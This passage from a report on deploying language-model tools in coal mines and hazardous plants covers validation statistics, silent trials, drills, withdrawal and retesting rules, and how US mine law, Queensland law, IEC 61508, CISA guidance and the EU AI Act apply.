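This comparison requires many cases when errors are rare. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs about 3,700 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that an error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes only about 93 per group by the same formula. A mine should therefore use difficult cases, on which supervisors often make mistakes. It will also need more than 93 answers per group if each supervisor provides several, because answers from the same person are not independent.

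In a silent trial, the tool receives real data and produces advice, but the people doing the work don't see it. The mine later compares the advice with what happened. Medical researchers use such trials, although *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that they get less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation. The leader of the wider project behind the review wants silent trials made mandatory (University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

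Silent trials are good at measuring false alarms. A monitor that makes an assessment every ten seconds makes about 778,000 in 90 days, nearly all of them in normal conditions. Silent trials can also expose delays and missing data that never came up on a test computer. They are much worse at measuring missed hazards. If a mine has two gas emergencies a year on average, a three-month trial has a 61% chance of including none.

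Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if the silent tool detects a real danger. One safety officer who isn't running the shift could read the most serious warnings as they arrive, check them with a separate instrument and step in if necessary. The mine should record each intervention, because interventions change the outcome that the trial is meant to measure.

Drills can show how a crew responds to the tool's advice, which a silent trial can't do because nobody on the shift sees the advice. Many mines already hold emergency exercises, and some crews could use the tool in one while others follow the normal procedure. Assessors should measure how long each crew takes to take the first correct action, including the time spent typing and reading. At least one drill should include a planted wrong answer, with an assessor ready to stop anyone from acting on it where there are real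 hazards. In another, the tool should go offline halfway through, to check that the crew can manage without it.

### Release and withdrawal

The first release should be small and easy to reverse. A mine might start with one day-shift team using the tool only to look up rules, then add other shifts after a few months without a severe error. Good results on lookups wouldn't justify using the tool for gas decisions, which need their own validation. Passing every test also doesn't give the tool legal approval.

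The mine should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the release. Sensible ones would be:

- one severe error, whether or not anyone acted on it
- a rise in answers that the documents or readings don't support
- a change in which sensors the tool can read
- supervisors who repeatedly overrule the tool or stop checking its answers

The second and third come from *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services. In either case, it recommends returning the agent to silent running until new tests justify using it again. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also recommends naming the people responsible for each stage. In a mine, one of them should be able to switch off the tool at any hour without asking permission.

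Going back to an earlier version of a tool doesn't undo what people have already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about software agents, and it applies equally to advice. The mine should log who received each answer so that it can quickly contact everyone who may still be relying on a wrong one.

### Retesting after a change

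A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. The vendor may replace the model, an engineer may reword its instructions, and the mine will regularly update its ventilation plan. Any of these changes can introduce an error that the old version didn't make, so 3,000 error-free answers from last year's version don't put an upper limit on this year's error rate.

Not every change needs the full procedure:

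| Change | Reasonable retest |
| --- | --- |
| One document | All cases that depend on it, including questions about the old version, and a sample of the others |
| Instructions to the model, or the way it searches documents | All severe cases and all earlier failures |
| New model | The full set with some unseen cases, then a new silent trial and a drill |
| New or moved sensors | Faulty-sensor and combined-hazard cases, then a short silent trial |

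Earlier failures and near misses should stay in the test set permanently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying them first, since this is the fastest way to find out whether an old problem has returned.

The new version can then run beside the old one on the same live questions without showing users its answers, as *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) suggests. If the two give different advice on 40 of 1,000 questions, experts can review those 40 first. This saves a lot of time but misses errors that both versions make, so the experts should also read a random sample of the answers on which the versions agree.

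Vendors sometimes update a model without telling their customers. The contract should require a fixed version and notice of any change, and the mine can also check for changes by asking the tool the same 50 questions every morning. If an update makes the tool fail on 5% of such questions, the first morning's check has a 92% chance of including at least one failure. If the tool fails on only 1%, the chance is 39%.

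## Rules and standards that apply before such a tool is used

A tool that passes its tests must still comply with the law. As of December 2026, the binding rules that matter most to a mine are the older ones on emergency plans, ventilation and electrical equipment. These rules cover the mine and its hardware, so complying with them does not show that a chatbot's advice is right. The EU's AI Act will add duties for some tools from December 2027, but it probably won't cover a tool that gives evacuation advice at a coal mine. Cybersecurity agencies have published the clearest official guidance on language models and safety decisions, but following it is voluntary.

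Laws, standards and guidance are not equally binding. A regulator can fine a mining company or stop its work for breaking a law. Guidance is only advice, and a technical standard binds a company only where a law or contract refers to it, although investigators may use the standard to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

### US mine law

The U.S. Code's *Communication facilities; locations and emergency response plans* requires every underground coal mine to have a written accident response plan approved by the Secretary of Labor. The plan must provide for evacuating everyone in danger and for keeping alive anyone who can't get out. It covers communication with the surface, tracking, breathable air, lifelines, training and coordination with rescuers. The Secretary reviews the plan at least every six months and must consider miners' comments.

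Stores of self-rescuers along the escape routes must be no further apart than an average miner could walk in 30 minutes. A crew carrying a stretcher would take much longer, so chatbot advice based only on the legal spacing could easily send the crew too far.

The law requires mine operators to update their plans for changes in operations and advances in technology, but it doesn't state whether a plan must cover a chatbot. A mine that wants to use one during evacuations would therefore be wise to include it in the plan and let the Secretary review it. A chatbot can't replace the two-way communication that the law requires, and the Secretary may not approve a plan that gives miners less protection than an existing mandatory standard.

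The operator remains responsible after approval. The same law requires a continuing programme to improve accident preparedness at each mine, and buying a tool from a vendor doesn't transfer that duty.

Rules also cover the device itself, because a spark can ignite methane. In the parts of a coal mine where gas is most likely to collect, federal rules allow only "permissible" electrical equipment, which the Mine Safety and Health Administration has approved as safe to use around explosive gas. An ordinary phone doesn't qualify. The U.S. Code also allows only approved electric lamps for portable light underground, so using the phone's torch is a problem too. But this approval concerns sparks and heat, not whether advice shown on the device, such as an escape route, is safe to follow.

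These provisions were written before chatbots existed and don't mention language models. It is unclear whether any mine regulator has taken an official position on language models, so an operator should ask its own regulator and get the answer in writing.

### Queensland

Queensland relies more on each mine to assess its own risks. Its Coal Mining Safety and Health Act 1999 requires every coal mine to have a safety and health management system, and to keep risk within acceptable limits and as low as reasonably achievable. Underground mines also need plans for main hazards such as gas, and for ventilation and emergency response.

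Very roughly, a US operator would first ask whether the chatbot fits the approved plan, while a Queensland operator would first have to show that it doesn't make the mine more dangerous. The effect on safety is harder to establish than fit with the plan, and it is much closer to what the validation procedure measures.

### Functional safety in industrial plants

US plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow OSHA's process safety management standard. Before such a plant changes its technology, equipment or procedures, it has to assess the effect on safety and train the people affected. Letting a language model change settings would almost certainly count as such a change, but giving operators a chatbot that searches manuals might not.

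Engineers who design automatic protection, such as safety instrumented systems, generally work to IEC 61508, the main international standard on functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, each level limits how often it may fail when needed:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure | Failure-free tests needed to show the upper limit |
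| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The last column isn't part of the standard. It applies the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, at 95% confidence.

Passing 299 tests would not qualify a language model for SIL 2, because the standard also requires a specification of what the function must do and a controlled process for developing the software to meet it. For a gas cut-off, the specification might be "disconnect the power at 2% methane". Nobody can write a comparable specification for a chatbot that must respond sensibly to whatever a supervisor types.

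ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) addresses this problem. It is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements. It covers three arrangements:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI
- AI that helps people design a safety function

The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing functional-safety standards can cover it fully, only with extra methods, or not at all. Language models are very unlikely to be fully covered. The second arrangement is therefore the most promising for them, because engineers can specify and test the conventional function without predicting everything the model might do. The simulated acetone plant in OperAItor used this arrangement, with interlocks that the model couldn't change.

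A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* covers requirements, and the other two parts cover guidance and examples. The examples were still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. If a vendor claims to comply with the series, the buyer should ask which part and which version.

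### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They advised that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators false but plausible information.

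This wording is strong, but it does not ban language models outright. The guidance accepts AI that gives operators recommendations. It describes predictive models as typically used near the machinery and language models as typically used in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant.

Whether a person or the model makes a decision depends on whether the person can check the model's advice. A control room operator who has time to check a recommended escape route against the mine's own map makes the decision, but if the operator has one minute and no other information, the model has effectively made it. Since people often follow wrong advice, having someone approve the answer isn't enough to ensure that a person makes the decision.

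For AI that does affect equipment, CISA and its partners recommend:

- limiting active control without a person involved
- a fallback to ordinary automation or manual operation
- sending data out of the control network, so the AI doesn't need permanent access to it
- comparing false alarms with how often real dangers occur

They also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice. A mine could make this enforceable by putting it in the contract.

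### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Employers who use such a system must inform workers before putting it into use and assign competent people to oversee it.

One way a tool can qualify is as a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover, or as such a product itself, if an outside body must assess the product. Those laws include the ones on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, so a language model built into a mine's gas-protection system could qualify.

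The other way a system can be high-risk is by having a use that is on a list. For infrastructure, the European Union (2024) lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mines and chemical plants aren't on the list, although a plant that also supplies gas or heat to the public might be partly covered. Some other listed uses can apply in any workplace, such as monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, so a camera system that records which miner stood too close to a machine could be high-risk.

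This means that a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, an example the European Commission gives. A chatbot that advises a coal mine on evacuation probably isn't high-risk unless it is part of a covered product, even though its mistakes could kill a whole crew.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

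It is unclear how this applies to advice. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would exclude merely informative functions in critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. But a wrong answer about an escape route can kill, even if the tool only provides information. The draft also predates the new definition by two months. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

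The July regulation also delayed the main duties, which had a general start date of 2 August 2026:

| Duty | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Support staff in learning to use AI | Already in force |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The first duty covers any mine in the EU that uses a chatbot at work, but it doesn't require staff to reach a specific level of knowledge. Machinery is now handled separately. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

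A high-risk tool that is already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside it would probably count as a significant change, while correcting a typo in its instructions would not. Many updates fall between the two.

### One model, three jobs

Suppose an underground coal mine uses the same language model to search its manuals, to advise the control room during an evacuation and to change the speed setpoint of the main fan. (The case is invented.) This is how the rules would probably apply, depending on where the mine is:

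| | Search manuals | Advise on evacuation | Change the fan speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US mine law | Approved device where gas may collect | The same, and advice that fits the approved response plan | A person must supervise changes that could affect safety |
| IEC 61508 | Normally doesn't apply | Normally doesn't apply to advice that a person acts on | Protective functions need to work independently of the model |
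| Cybersecurity agencies' guidance | Compatible | Advises against it if the model makes the decision | Keep a person involved and a fallback ready |
| EU AI Act | Staff learning only | Probably not high-risk | Depends on which product law covers the fan and its controls |

A supervisor who types three gas readings into a tool meant for searching manuals and asks whether the crew may stay is using it for a safety decision. In the EU, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must help with documents and testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A mine that builds a safety tool on a general chatbot should therefore read the vendor's terms first, because it could end up with the provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

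Evacuation advice has the largest gap between danger and regulation. The US response plan covers the evacuation, but its requirements don't set an error rate for software that advises on it, so most of the protection has to come from the mine's own testing and the people in the control room.

The clearest rule applies to the fan. US ventilation rules require a person chosen by the operator to supervise any intentional change to the main airflow that could materially affect safety. The mine must first cut the power in the affected areas, and only the people making the change may be underground. It would be very hard to follow these rules if a model adjusted the fan every few minutes to save electricity. Very small adjustments might not count as material, but the mine should settle that with the regulator before connecting a model to the fan.

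### Who is responsible when advice causes harm

US mine law generally holds the operator responsible for a violation even when the operator isn't at fault. Following a chatbot in good faith is therefore no defence, although it might reduce the penalty. An injured miner's claim against the software vendor is much less certain, because it can depend on state law and on whether a court treats the software as a product. The EU's new product-liability rules treat software as a product and are due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026.

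The guidance from CISA and its partners holds humans responsible for functional safety and recommends assigning roles clearly in advance. This is sensible because the vendor, software installer, safety officer and supervisor can otherwise each assume that someone else has checked the tool's answer.

Schulte, Kander and colleagues, from NIOSH and other organisations, raise the same concern in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review published in November 2026. They screened more than 20,000 publications, analysed 216, and describe 14 types of potential hazard that AI poses to workers, from job loss to physical injury. Incorrect advice could lead to injury, and accidents may become more likely when responsibility for protecting workers is spread too thinly.

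The review is useful as a list of things to check, but it is weak evidence of how often AI hurts people. The first author drew up the 14 types before the review, which neither added nor rejected any. Only 27 sources concerned physical injury, and 11 of those were primary research. The review also excluded publications that dealt only with AI's benefits to workers or its use in safety practice, so it can't show whether a safety chatbot prevents more harm than it causes.

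It reports a correlation of 0.717 between AI adoption by businesses and workplace accident rates across EU countries in 2021. This doesn't show that AI caused accidents, since countries whose companies adopt AI early may also record accidents more completely. Most of that AI also had nothing to do with safety advice.

Skill loss may be the more important warning for mines. Schulte and colleagues found 35 sources on it, nine of them primary research. A supervisor who has relied on a chatbot for years may be less able to interpret gas levels when the network fails, and would still be responsible for the crew. Schulte and colleagues recommend training and human oversight, among other measures. But fewer than half of the sources in their review proposed any controls, and almost none of those controls had been tested.
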